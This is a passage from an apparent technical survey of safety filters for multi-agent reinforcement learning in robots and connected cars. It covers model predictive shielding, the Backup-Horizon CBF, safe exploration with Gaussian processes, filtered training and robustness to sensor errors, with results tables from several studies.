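*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) runs this check by simulation while the robot is moving. At each step, a program calculates where the proposed action would take the robot, then simulates the backup from there for up to N steps. If the simulated robot comes to rest without leaving the safe set, the real robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the first step of the backup.

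Bastani calls a state recoverable if the backup leads from it to a safe standstill. He proves by induction that a robot starting in a recoverable state always has a safe option. An action that passes the check leads to another recoverable state. If an action fails the check, the robot starts a braking manoeuvre that an earlier check found safe, and the rest of that manoeuvre stays available.

In the example, the car may keep its speed for another step if at least 8.3 m will remain afterwards. It drives at 10 m/s until the gap is about 9.3 m and then brakes fully. The learned policy takes over again as soon as one of its proposals passes the filter, so the car does not have to stop.

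This requires much less computation than a discrete shield, which has to classify every state beforehand. The filter checks one state per step, and its computing time grows in proportion to N. It also works on an unfamiliar layout, provided the robot knows where the obstacles are. Engineers can train the backup by reinforcement learning. A poor backup makes the filter reject more actions but does not make it unsafe, because the simulation tests the backup each time.

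Bastani assumes the robot's motion is known exactly and contains no randomness. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) extends the method to random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the known model with a learned one that estimates its uncertainty, so recovery is guaranteed only with high probability.

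### Braking only the agents that need to

A team could use the same method by treating all its members as one large robot. But if one car in the roundabout then proposed an unsafe action, all 16 would have to brake.

*MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019), short for multi-agent model predictive shielding, lets some agents brake while the others continue. With 16 cars, there are 65,536 ways to choose which ones brake, too many to simulate at every step. MAMPS therefore starts by simulating every agent following the learned policy for one step and then braking. Any agent that would collide before stopping switches to its backup policy of braking immediately, and MAMPS repeats the simulation.

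The repetition is necessary because braking can create a new danger. In one example, three robots drive in a group and the middle one heads for an obstacle. If it brakes, the robot on its right would run into it, so that robot has to brake too, while the robot on the left can continue. If the search gets stuck, the whole team brakes, which is always safe from a recoverable state. For 16 cars, the search takes at most 17 rounds.

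Zhang, Bastani and Kumar tested MAMPS in simulation with three or four agents and as many obstacles, over 500 episodes per setting. With four agents and four obstacles, the learned policy alone kept an agent safe for a whole episode less than half the time, although it was trained with a collision penalty. MAMPS and the version that brakes the whole team both prevented all collisions, but agents with MAMPS reached their goals far more often than those under whole-team braking, in many cases about ten times as often. With three agents, they reached almost as many goals as agents without a shield, but with four they reached far fewer, probably because they had to brake for each other more often.

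MAMPS needs a central computer that knows every agent's state and proposed action. In *R3R* (2025), each agent instead commits to a trajectory that ends in a safe backup. Before changing its plan, an agent checks the new trajectory against the others' committed trajectories, so the agents can plan at different times. *GAMBIT* (2026), a learned planner for robot teams, also keeps a collision-free stopping trajectory for each robot. This serves the same purpose as the "stay" action on a grid, where a robot can always avoid a collision by not moving, but it also reserves the space that a robot with momentum needs to stop.

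### The cost of judging an action by its backup

Model predictive shielding can output only the proposed action or the backup. If the proposed speed is slightly too high, the car brakes fully, even if easing off would have been enough.

The check can also reject a harmless action. Suppose a car is about to cross a junction and would clear it before the next car arrives. If it entered and braked immediately, it would stop in the other car's path. The check rejects the crossing because of this stop, although the policy would not have stopped there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "safety evaluation on backup" and compares how three methods deal with it.

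One of them, gatekeeper, also tests plans that follow the policy for longer before braking. At the junction, it could accept a plan to drive across and brake on the far side. Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. However, gatekeeper has to simulate many possible switching times, and the result depends on how far ahead it simulates.

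The third method, the backup control barrier function, uses the backup only to define which states are safe. It then computes the smallest correction that keeps the robot in those states, so the robot can brake gently. The method predicts the robot's motion over a fixed period, at the end of which the robot must be in a set of states already known to be safe.

### The Backup-Horizon CBF

Xu and colleagues developed the Backup-Horizon CBF for the connected cars in the roundabout. It also searches for the smallest correction, but its prediction continues until every car has stopped. Stopping from 50 km/h takes up to 26 steps, or 2.6 seconds. Each car's backup is to brake as hard as possible while steering along the centre of its lane.

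The method treats each car as a rectangle when it calculates safety margins. Many filters enclose each robot in a circle, but a circle around a car 4.6 m long and 2 m wide has a diameter of 5 m, so two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes would appear to overlap. For a pair of rectangles, the margin is the exact distance between them minus the required 10 cm. If they overlap, the distance is negative and gives the depth of the overlap. For the lane edges, which consist of short straight segments, the margin is a lower bound on the true distance.

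Let x̄₁, x̄₂, …, x̄_N be the joint states that the model predicts if all the cars start braking now. The backup value of a safety requirement with margin h is the smallest margin on the way to the standstill:

B(x) = min { h(x̄₁), h(x̄₂), …, h(x̄_N) }.

The filter applies the discrete barrier condition to this value instead of the present margin:

B(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(present state), with 0 < λ ≤ 1.

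In the braking example, B is the gap that would remain after a full stop. At a gap of 9.8 m, ignoring the required clearance, B is 9.8 − 8.3 = 1.5 m. With λ = 0.5, B may fall by at most 0.75 m in one step. Holding speed would reduce B by 1 m, so the car has to brake, but only at about 1.5 m/s².

| Filter | Gap at which it first intervenes | First correction |
|---|---|---|
| One step, 20% | 5 m | None possible |
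| Model predictive shielding | 9.3 m | Full braking |
| Backup-Horizon CBF, λ = 0.5 | 10.3 m | Gentle braking that becomes harder |

Full braking by all the cars never lowers B, because the cars then carry out the manoeuvre already in the prediction. So if every backup value is nonnegative, the joint backup satisfies all the conditions at once, and the conditions cannot conflict. This rules out cases like the three drones in the corridor, which were safe in pairs but not as a team. This kind of filter would have slowed the outer drones while they still had room to stop without help from the middle one.

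The drawback is that the filter treats a state as unsafe if braking along the lane would fail, even if a car could still swerve or accelerate out of danger.

### Dividing a pair's margin between two cars

The condition for a pair depends on the controls of both cars, but each car has to choose its own control without knowing the other's. Letting each car use half of the permitted decrease, on the assumption that the other one brakes, can fail over a finite time step. Distances and headings change nonlinearly, so when both cars deviate from their predicted braking, the two changes together can bring them closer than the sum of their separate effects would.

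Xu and colleagues avoid this by measuring both cars' deviations along the same line. For each predicted moment, the two braking predictions give two rectangles a distance d̄ apart, and the line follows the direction that separates them. Along it, the cars may together use up

η = d̄ − ε − (1 − λ) · B,

where ε is the required clearance of 10 cm. Each car gets a share of η, and the shares add up to 1. No corner of a car may come closer to the other car than its share allows, compared with the nearest corner in its own braking prediction.

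Suppose the braking predictions of two cars come within 2.1 m, so B is 2 m. With λ = 0.5, the cars can use 2.1 − 0.1 − 1 = 1 m at that moment. Earlier in the prediction, when they are 6 m apart, they can use 4.9 m. The car that has the other one ahead of it receives the larger share. If one car follows another with centres 10 m apart, the rear car receives 76% and the front car 24%. An equal division would give the front car room it cannot use while it drives away.

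Each car broadcasts its state and route once per step. Both cars can then calculate the same line and η, so they do not need to exchange their planned controls. Like the fixed shares of Wang and colleagues, this method rules out some safe joint actions. Cars that cannot reach each other before both have stopped can ignore each other.

### An exact check with a fallback

Finding the smallest correction under these conditions is hard because the distances between turning rectangles do not depend linearly on the controls. The filter therefore solves an approximation, a quadratic program with linearised conditions, and tests the resulting control against the original conditions. If the control fails, the filter adds the violated conditions and solves the program again, up to three times. If no control passes, the car uses its backup, which always satisfies the original conditions. An error in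 the approximation can therefore make a car brake unnecessarily but cannot cause a collision in the model.

The guarantee requires an exact motion model, a safe start from which the team can still avoid collisions, and cooperative cars whose messages arrive without loss or delay. Any car that joins later must also leave the team able to avoid collisions.

Xu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. In all four tests, the simulator moved the cars with the same equations the filter uses for its predictions. A result of zero collisions therefore confirms the proof and the software, but does not show how well the model matches a real car.

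### Training with a longer look ahead

The first test used the backup value in the reward, without any filter. Training penalised each car by how much its proposed action violated the condition on B. For comparison, other policies trained with the time-to-collision penalty or a penalty based on the one-step condition. Xu and colleagues trained ten policies with each reward, five on the roundabout and five on an intersection, then ran each policy on both maps.

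| Safety reward | Collisions per km, own map | Collisions per km, unseen map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Backup horizon | 0.05 | 0.59 |

On the training map, all three groups got roughly the same number of cars to their exits per second. The one-step penalty did little better than time to collision on that map and worse on the unseen one, so the improvement came from looking ahead to the standstill. But even the safest policies had more than one collision every two kilometres on the unseen map.

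### Comparing filters on unsafe policies

The second test applied different filters to ten policies from early in training, which drove fast and collided often. Each filter had 60 one-minute runs with 12 or 16 cars, about 14 hours of driving in total. Xu and colleagues also counted the runs in which a backup value became negative. When a backup value is negative, braking no longer guarantees safety, even if the cars avoid a collision.

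| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps | Cars reaching exits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Worst one-step filter | 1.22 | 60 | – | 0.75 |
| One-step filter with exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best one-step filter | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Backup barrier with fixed horizon | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
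| Backup horizon with equal split | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step in which the quadratic program had no solution. Cars still collided when the one-step filter modeled them as exact rectangles, but they did not collide under a backup-horizon filter that enclosed them in less accurate rounded capsules. The capsules only doubled the number of fallbacks, to 6.9.

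Model predictive shielding was as safe as the Backup-Horizon CBF, and almost as many cars reached their exits. But cars switched to the backup about once in 15 steps with model predictive shielding, compared with about once in 300 with the Backup-Horizon CBF. The main benefit of the more complicated Backup-Horizon CBF is therefore smoother intervention. An engineer who can accept frequent hard braking could use model predictive shielding instead.

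The choice of λ had little effect. The filter prevented all collisions at values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and only 0.1 noticeably reduced the flow of cars, to 1.02 per second.

A central version of the filter, which chose all the controls together, was no safer, and about as many cars reached their exits. It needed more fallbacks (7.4) because it switched both cars of a pair to braking where the decentralised version could switch only one. It also took 81 ms per step, against 13 ms for the decentralised filter. In a separate timing test on the roundabout, the central filter took longer than the available 100 ms with 20 or more cars. The decentralised filter took 8 ms on average with 50 cars, assuming that each car has its own processor. Cars in dense traffic drive more slowly and can reach fewer others before they stop, so the number of neighbours per car levels off.

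### Fine-tuning the policies and comparing them with human drivers

In the third test, the unsafe policies continued training with a filter and a penalty for each correction it made. The Backup-Horizon CBF prevented every collision in all 20 training runs. Without a filter, policies with the time-to-collision reward averaged 2.29 collisions per kilometre during this training.

Training with the filter also made the policies themselves safer. When Xu and colleagues switched the filter off afterwards, the collision rate had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, whereas training without a filter had lowered it only to 0.59. The number of cars reaching their exits rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the policies were not avoiding collisions by standing still. When switched on, the filter now changed 6.1% of their actions, down from 13.7%. Policies trained with model predictive shielding also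 ended at 0.04 collisions per kilometre, so the filter's gentler corrections brought no measurable advantage here.

The fourth test ran ten fine-tuned policies with the filter on and compared them with human drivers recorded by a drone at the Neuweiler roundabout. The recordings contain 1,264 cars and vans that drove 115 km in total. Xu and colleagues replaced each vehicle with a simulated one that entered at the same time, place and speed and followed the same route.

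| | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Vehicles that stopped before the ring | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Median jerk | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

No simulated vehicle collided or touched a lane edge. About 90% of the time saved came before the vehicles merged into the ring. Human drivers were more likely than not to enter ahead of a vehicle already in the ring only if it was at least 3.9 seconds away, while the policies' threshold was 1.4 seconds.

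The filter has no right-of-way rule and permits any entry from which all the vehicles can still stop. In one case, a vehicle in the ring had to slow from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another in. In the same situation, the human driver had waited 5.4 seconds to enter. Part of the gain therefore comes from changing who goes first, and part from radio messages that told each car the others' routes. The test left out pedestrians and cyclists. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times as high as with human drivers, because neither the reward nor the filter limits it. Passengers would probably find the ride uncomfortable.

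### Teams of different robots

Robots of different kinds need different backups. One with separately driven wheels can turn on the spot, while a car-like robot loses the ability to turn as it slows down. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, give each of five types of robot its own braking manoeuvre. When robots come close, the filter mixes their proposed controls with their backups:

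u = u_backup + λ · (u_proposed − u_backup).

Here λ is the fraction of the correction towards the proposed control that the robots may keep, not the decay rate of a barrier. The filter tries values from 1 down to 0 and uses the first that leaves every pair of nearby robots able to brake safely. At λ = 0, all the robots brake, so a solution always exists if the team starts in a recoverable state and any robots that come into range are recoverable too.

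All robots linked by a chain of close neighbours must use the same λ. When each robot chose its own value in a simulation with 30 robots, the combined controls failed the safety check in 26 of 50 trials, although each robot had approved its own part. The corner shares of Xu and colleagues address the same problem without requiring the cars to agree on a value. With a common λ, one difficult encounter can slow the whole chain. Full braking rose from 0.7% to 8.6% of the steps in which robots were close to each other.

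Kim, Zhang and colleagues compared several filters in 50 random trials with 30 robots. A hand-written controller, rather than a learned policy, steered the robots towards their goals.

| Filter | Robots that arrived in time | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate braking model for each type | 85.6% | 0% |
| One braking model for all types | 75.8% | 28% |
| Barrier function without a backup check | 90.2% | 86% |
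| Backup barrier with linearised conditions | 60.5% | 84% |

The backup barrier performed much worse here than the similar filter in the roundabout study, which had no collisions. The filters, robots and traffic differed between the studies, and a violation here means that two robots came closer than required, whether or not they touched. Still, the result shows that having a backup is not enough if the filter only approximates the backup's effect. The full method prevented all violations, but about one robot in seven did not reach its goal within 50 seconds, compared with one in 50 in teams of ten.

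Kim, Zhang and colleagues also tested the filter on five real wheeled robots that had to cross a shared central area at up to 0.3 m/s. All five reached their goals without a collision, whereas two robots collided when the barrier function ran without the backup check. This was a single demonstration with robots slow enough to stop in very little space, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on cars at 50 km/h.

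## Avoiding collisions while the team is still learning

Safe exploration means the safety limits hold during training as well as for the finished policy. This matters most when training uses real robots, because early accidents can break equipment or injure people.

To avoid unsafe actions, the team has to identify them, but it learns to do this from data it collects by acting. Some knowledge therefore has to come from outside the team's own experience. Engineers can supply a small region they know to be safe, from which the team explores outwards, or a model of the robots' motion that a filter can use to check every action from the first step.

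### Expanding a known safe region

Suppose drones survey a nature reserve where some areas have dangerous winds. Let q(v) be the highest wind speed a drone can withstand minus the wind speed at location v, so v is safe if q(v) ≥ 0. This safety function is unknown, but the drones can measure it, with some error, wherever they are.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model of such an unknown function. From the measurements so far, it calculates an estimate μ(v) and a standard deviation σ(v) for every location, including those that no drone has visited. The standard deviation is small near a measurement and larger far away. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the true value:

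l(v) = μ(v) − β·σ(v) and u(v) = μ(v) + β·σ(v).

A larger β makes it more likely that the true value lies between them. The drones also need a limit on how quickly conditions can change. If q changes by at most L per metre, a location v is safe whenever some location z in the known safe region satisfies

l(z) − L · d(v, z) ≥ 0,

where d(v, z) is the distance between the two.

For example, if the estimated margin at z is 3 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, β is 3 and L is 0.1 m/s per metre, the lower bound is 1.5 m/s and the drones may fly up to 15 m from z. If more measurements at z reduce the standard deviation to 0.2 m/s, the lower bound rises to 2.4 m/s and the permitted distance to 24 m. The upper bound is then 3.6 m/s, so further measurements at z could extend this distance to 36 m at most. To get further, a drone has to fly towards the edge of the region and measure there. It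 may do so only if it can also return by a safe route.

*Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control* (Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach from one agent to a team. Its algorithm, SafeMAC, positions drones so that together they observe as many gorilla nests as possible without entering extreme weather. Each drone observes a disc around its position, and nests in overlapping discs count only once. The locations of the nests and of the dangerous weather are unknown, so the algorithm models the density of nests with one Gaussian process and safety with another.

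SafeMAC first places the discs optimistically, choosing from all areas that might still prove safe those with the highest upper bound on nest density. It chooses the best disc for the first drone, then the best remaining one for the second, and so on. Each drone then has to measure the density at the point in its disc where the density is most uncertain. If that point is not yet known to be safe, the drone first takes safety measurements inside the safe region, at places that could extend the region towards the point. Once the density in the discs is well known, the drones check any parts of the discs whose safety is still uncertain. If new measurements rule out an area, SafeMAC places the discs again.

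Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no drone ever visits an unsafe location. This guarantee covers the whole team for the whole mission, so it is much stronger than a limit for each pair at each step. They also prove that SafeMAC finishes in finite time and achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage the drones could safely reach, less a small tolerance. The 63% factor arises because SafeMAC chooses the discs one at a time, since finding the best combination is computationally intractable for large problems.

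The guarantee requires every drone to start at a safe location and move exactly as planned. The safety function must also be as smooth as the model assumes. If the edge of a storm is sharper than L allows, a drone can fly into it. The function does not change with time, so the guarantee doesn't cover a moving storm.

The experiments simulated three drones on a 30-by-30 grid, with 50 test cases in each of three environments. One environment used real nest counts from the Kagwene Gorilla Sanctuary, with cloud cover as a stand-in for bad weather. Prajapat and colleagues compared SafeMAC with two alternatives. The first explored the whole reachable area before looking for good positions. It achieved similar coverage, but SafeMAC was up to 50% more sample-efficient. The second stayed in the region already known to be safe and measured safety only incidentally. It finished quickly but often ended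 up in poor positions. All these tests fixed β at 3, whereas the proof uses a value that grows with the number of measurements.

### When a place is safe for one drone but not for two

SafeMAC's safety function depends on one location at a time, so it can mark a storm or a wall, but not a place that is dangerous only because another drone is there.

*Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2020) separates states that are unsafe for a single agent from states that are unsafe for the agents jointly. A state is individually safe if its reward, which the agent estimates with a Gaussian process, is above a threshold. Every agent knows in advance which states are jointly unsafe, such as two drones in the same spot. The agents see each other's positions and past actions but do not communicate, so each has to predict where the others will go next.

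The agent assumes that the other agents want the same reward and choose actions by a mixture of common exploration strategies, which it estimates from their past behaviour. It may take an action only if it expects to stay individually safe, can return to known safe states, and has an estimated probability of at least 70% of avoiding a jointly unsafe state. For example, if its only neighbour has at most a 20% chance of entering an area, the agent may go there as long as the other conditions are met, but it may not if that chance is 40%. If no action meets all the conditions, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated joint risk.

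Zhu and colleagues tested their new method on a simulated Mars rover among 19 others that made no attempt to avoid collisions. The rover had to avoid both low ground and the other rovers. It was safer than rovers using any of the comparison algorithms, and it visited only slightly fewer new places than one whose algorithm didn't account for the others. In another simulation, two quadcopters carried an item that they would lose if they moved too far apart. The new method again kept the team safe for longer than the alternative.

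These results show that the method reduces risk during exploration, but not that it prevents every collision. The threshold permits an estimated 30% risk at every step, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how accurate the assumed model of the other agents is. The method also looks only one step ahead, which Zhu and colleagues name as a limitation, and they had not tested it on real robots.

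### Training with a filter in the loop

If engineers have a good motion model, they can use a safety filter from the start of training. The learning algorithm then has two actions for each step, the proposed one and the executed one, and can learn from either or both.

Suppose a car may enter a roundabout at no more than 30 km/h, and the filter reduces any higher proposal to 30. Proposals of 35, 40 and 50 km/h then all lead to the same motion and the same reward. If the algorithm stores the proposal, it learns that 50 km/h is as good as 30, so training doesn't lower its proposals. If it stores the executed action, it learns the correct value of 30 km/h but gets no data on 50, and its critic may overestimate the value of actions that never appear in the data.

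While the filter stays on, this does not make the car unsafe. But the policy relies on the filter for corrections, and engineers cannot tell from the rewards how dangerous its proposals are. A penalty for each correction restores the missing signal:

r′ = r − w · ‖u_proposed − u_executed‖².

With w = 0.001 and speeds in km/h, the penalty is 0.025 for a proposed speed of 35, 0.1 for 40 and 0.4 for 50.

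*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) also changed the reward during filtered training, and tested the approach on a single robot in simulation and on a real quadcopter. In *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Learning for Dynamic Network Bridging* (2024), neighbouring agents instead include information about the filter's interventions in the messages they exchange. The paper reports that this improved coordination.

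### Three robots and a predictive filter

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation*, Dawood, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested filtered training with three wheeled robots that have to stay close together. The robots have no individual targets, but must move the centre of their formation to a target while keeping set distances from each other. The researchers gave each robot a filter based on model predictive control.

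The filter searches for controls that stay close to the policy's proposal, avoid large later movements and keep the robot away from its two neighbours and the nearest obstacle. The learning algorithm stores the proposed action and subtracts a penalty for each correction. The policy also receives the last executed action as an observation.

With the filter, the average formation error fell below 0.5 m within about 1,000 training episodes, compared with about 4,000 without it. Dawood and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the lack of collisions, which end episodes early. Driving time probably fell by less than a factor of four, because episodes without collisions last longer.

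After training, the researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials with obstacles. The comparison policies used multi-agent soft actor-critic (MASAC), a standard learning algorithm that reuses stored experience.

| Controller | Reached the target | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.2% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Same policy, filter switched off | 96.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| MASAC without filter | 51.8% | 26.3% | 21.9% |
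| MASAC trained and tested with filter | 60.3% | 0% | 39.7% |
| Predictive control without learning | 6.9% | 0% | 93.1% |

The policy had thus learned to avoid most collisions on its own but still needed the filter to avoid the rest. The filter also eliminated collisions for MASAC, although many of those runs then timed out. The controller without learning had a harder task than it was designed for, because it had to treat the target for the centre as every robot's own target.

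On three real robots, the full method had no collisions in ten runs from five starting arrangements. MASAC without a filter averaged between 0.5 and 2.5 collisions per run, depending on the arrangement. From a face-to-face start, robots with the filter turned and left one at a time, while robots without it touched as they pushed past each other. Because there were only ten runs, the true chance of a collision with the full method could still be as high as 26% per run, at 95% confidence.

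Dawood and colleagues measured no collisions, but they did not prove that the filter always prevents them. The filter's optimisation only penalises short distances, so in principle it could allow a collision if avoiding it carried a larger penalty. They also showed untrained policies moving real robots safely under the filter, but they did all the training in simulation. It took 25 hours, and they estimate that it would take about 100 hours on real robots.

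### Why a filtered policy can fail without its filter

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found a much larger gap in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They wanted to train with a central barrier-function filter and then remove it, so that the finished team would need no central computer. Three simulated robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side past four obstacles. Soft actor-critic with the filter had no collisions during training, but the same policies collided in 98% of episodes when the filter was off.

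The filter gives different proposals the same outcome. It also keeps the team out of near-collision states, so the stored data contain no examples of how to get out of them. Without the filter, a small error can take the robots into such a state, which the policy was never trained to handle.

Gadipudi and colleagues address each cause separately. They store both actions but train the policy only on the executed ones, using implicit Q-learning, which doesn't have to estimate the value of any action outside the data. To cover the missing states, they generate artificial ones in which robots head towards each other, a wall or an obstacle. They then calculate what the filter would do in these states and train the policy to copy it, which is called distillation. No robot has to enter these states, so training stays free of collisions.

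The comparison method is an adapted version of CBF-RL, a method for single robots that adds a barrier-based reward and a penalty for corrections. The table gives results without the filter.

| Training | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goals | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| CBF-RL | 44.0% | 11.4% | – |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
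| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

A penalty for corrections is therefore not always enough. In this crowded task, every route passes close to something, and CBF-RL made the robots too cautious to reach their destinations, yet they still collided often. Dawood and colleagues got much better results with a penalty, but their task, filter and training differed in many ways.

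Almost all the safety in the best policies came from distillation. Policies that only copied the filter's corrections to a simple hand-written controller did nearly as well with three robots and were safer with 16. When Gadipudi and colleagues gave reinforcement learning more weight, the share of robots that arrived rose to as much as 97.9%. There were still no collisions in the three-robot task, but collisions increased in larger teams.

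There is also a partial guarantee for robots that can change their velocity instantly. If the policy never lets a safety margin shrink more than ν faster than the barrier condition allows, the robots overstep the margin by at most ν/α, where α is the barrier's decay rate. With α = 3 per second and ν = 0.15 m/s, that is 5 cm, less than the 7.5 cm of spare room around each obstacle. The overstep does not grow with time. However, the excess has to stay within ν in every state the team visits, and training measures it only in sampled states. For robots with momentum, the error in the calculation can use up most of the spare room, so the case for their safety depends on tests.

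Policies that used only local observations had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without a filter, although 600 of these episodes had just one robot. Gadipudi and colleagues then used policies to fly teams of three and five drones, also without a filter, with positions supplied by a motion-capture system. In 17 of 18 flights, all the drones reached their goals without contact.

### Barrier values as a reward

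Engineers can also use a barrier function during training without correcting any action. Xu and Alrifaee do this for the model cars at their simulated intersection. At each step, they calculate

ψ = h(next state) − h(present state) + α · h(present state),

which is negative if the joint action breaks the discrete barrier condition. (They approximate the next state's margin from its rates of change.) The car then receives a penalty of −ψ/ψ_max, up to a maximum of 1, and no penalty if ψ is positive. With ψ_max = 0.2, a value of −0.05 costs 0.25. Two cars that are close but moving apart usually incur no penalty, whereas a penalty based on distance would punish both.

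The score is again exits minus collisions in one minute, less the deduction for rough driving. Xu and Alrifaee trained policies with a range of thresholds for each type of reward. They also calculated how much a safety filter would have corrected the best policies.

| Safety reward | Mean score | Standard deviation | Best score | Correction needed, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier value | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
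| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier reward's main advantage is that it is easier to tune. Time to collision did almost as well with the best thresholds, but far worse with most other settings.

This is still a penalty, with the weaknesses of penalties. The cars collided during training and restarted from an entry. The reward also averages the penalty over all other cars, so in a team of ten, the worst possible violation with one neighbour lowers a car's reward by 0.037 per step, while driving at full speed along its route raises it by up to 0.1.

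A later comparison by the same group found little gain from a barrier reward that looks one step ahead. The size of the vehicles may explain the difference. The model cars drive at up to 1 m/s and can stop in 0.2 seconds, or two time steps, so looking one step ahead covers half of the stopping time. The full-size cars in the later study need up to 26 steps to stop.

### Whether to filter from the first step

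Filtering from the start can hinder exploration. If the filter stops two robots whenever they approach a doorway together, they may never learn that one could go through first. They may instead learn to stand still or take a long detour that needs no corrections. Choi and colleagues got better routes when they introduced their filter gradually.

In contrast, Dawood and colleagues found that their robots learned faster with the filter on. The two results are compatible because a filter removes some useful attempts but also prevents collisions that would cut others short. *Safety Filtering While Training* likewise found that unfiltered training did not converge if each violation ended the episode. Which effect is larger depends on how much freedom the filter leaves the robots and what happens after a collision.

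Introducing the filter gradually gives up safety early in training, when the policy is at its worst, so this approach suits only simulators. On real robots, the filter has to stay on, and exploration has to improve in some other way. Gadipudi and colleagues used a hand-written controller to propose the actions in about 30% of cases, so that the stored data always included robots reaching their goals. The filter checked these actions too.

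Engineers can also train the policy in simulation first, then continue training on the real robots with the filter on. Xu and colleagues followed this order when they fine-tuned policies with the Backup-Horizon CBF, but they ran both stages in simulation.

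## Faulty sensors, lost messages and drivers who do not cooperate

Most collision-free tests ran in simulators that gave every robot exact positions, delivered every message without delay and moved the robots by the same equations the filter used. The proofs, including the one for the Backup-Horizon CBF, make similar assumptions. Garg and colleagues rate shielding, in which they include barrier and predictive filters, as the only family of methods whose guarantee holds in both theory and practice. That rating depends on these assumptions, and real sensors, radios, drivers and tyres can each violate one of them.

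### Wrong positions

An ordinary barrier filter applies its condition to the measured distance. Suppose a robot must stay at least 4 m from another vehicle, but its sensor reports every distance as 2 m too long. The filter lets the robot approach until the measured distance is 4 m, at which point the true distance is only 2 m.

Averaging more readings doesn't reduce a steady offset. If the errors were instead random and independent, each up to 3 m in either direction, the average of ten readings would have a standard deviation of only about 0.55 m. An attacker who can alter a robot's observations is worse than a steady offset, because the attacker can make the error largest when the robots are closest.

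A robust barrier function protects against any error up to a stated size. If the measured state is x̂ = x + w, where x is the true state and w the error, the filter accepts a control u only if

ḣ(x̂ − w, u) + κ(h(x̂ − w)) ≥ 0 for every error w of size at most ε.

With ε = 2 m, the robot in the example stops at a measured distance of 6 m, so the true distance is between 4 and 8 m. This holds whether the error comes from fog, a cheap sensor or an attacker, as long as it stays within ε. The probabilistic certificates of Luo and colleagues allow smaller distances by leaving out the least likely errors, but an attacker has no reason to avoid those errors.

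*Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) combines a robust barrier with a learned policy for connected cars. The policy picks a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or staying in lane at a certain throttle. A predictive controller then calculates the acceleration and steering, and the barrier keeps other vehicles outside an ellipse that grows with the car's speed.

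MAPPO trains the policies with an additional critic, which estimates the lowest return that wrong observations could cause. Training favours actions for which this estimate is still high, so it does not require false observations.

The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator that also controlled the "human" drivers. At an intersection, three connected cars met two human-driven cars that ran a red light at about 10 m/s. On a highway, three connected cars drove behind three human-driven ones, one of which braked suddenly. Each connected car had exact data on its own state but received wrong positions and speeds for the others. Some errors were random, up to 3 in either direction, presumably in metres and metres per second. Others were steady, at roughly 4 to 5, and affected either all vehicles for part of an episode or some vehicles throughout.

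| Method | Intersection, no errors | Intersection, with errors | Highway, no errors | Highway, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training, robust barrier | 0 in 50 | 0 in 150 | 0 in 50 | 0 in 150 |
| Ordinary training, same controller | 0 in 50 | 0 in 150 | 0 in 50 | 0 in 150 |
| Earlier barrier check, simpler controller | 3 in 50 | 4 in 150 | 0 in 50 | 5 in 150 |
| Hand-written rules, predictive controller | 2 in 50 | 6 in 150 | – | – |
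| Learned policy without a filter | 33 in 50 | 107 in 150 | 35 in 50 | 110 in 150 |

The entries are collisions and episodes. The earlier barrier check comes from a line of work that gives each connected car its own safety module, consisting of a barrier function and a basic feedback controller. The check prevented most collisions, but at the intersection its cars earned less than half the efficiency score of those using the new method.

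These results are strong evidence for using a filter, but they show little about wrong observations. The unfiltered policy collided almost as often without errors (68%) as with them (72%), so the errors made the task only slightly harder. Zhang and colleagues did not test the same controller with an ordinary barrier, which would have shown how much the robust barrier adds. Robust training did not measurably improve safety, because the ordinary policy with the same controller also had no collisions, but it raised the efficiency score at the intersection by about 4%.

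As with other barrier filters, the optimisation problem may have no solution, and training penalises the policy whenever that happens.

### Late and missing messages

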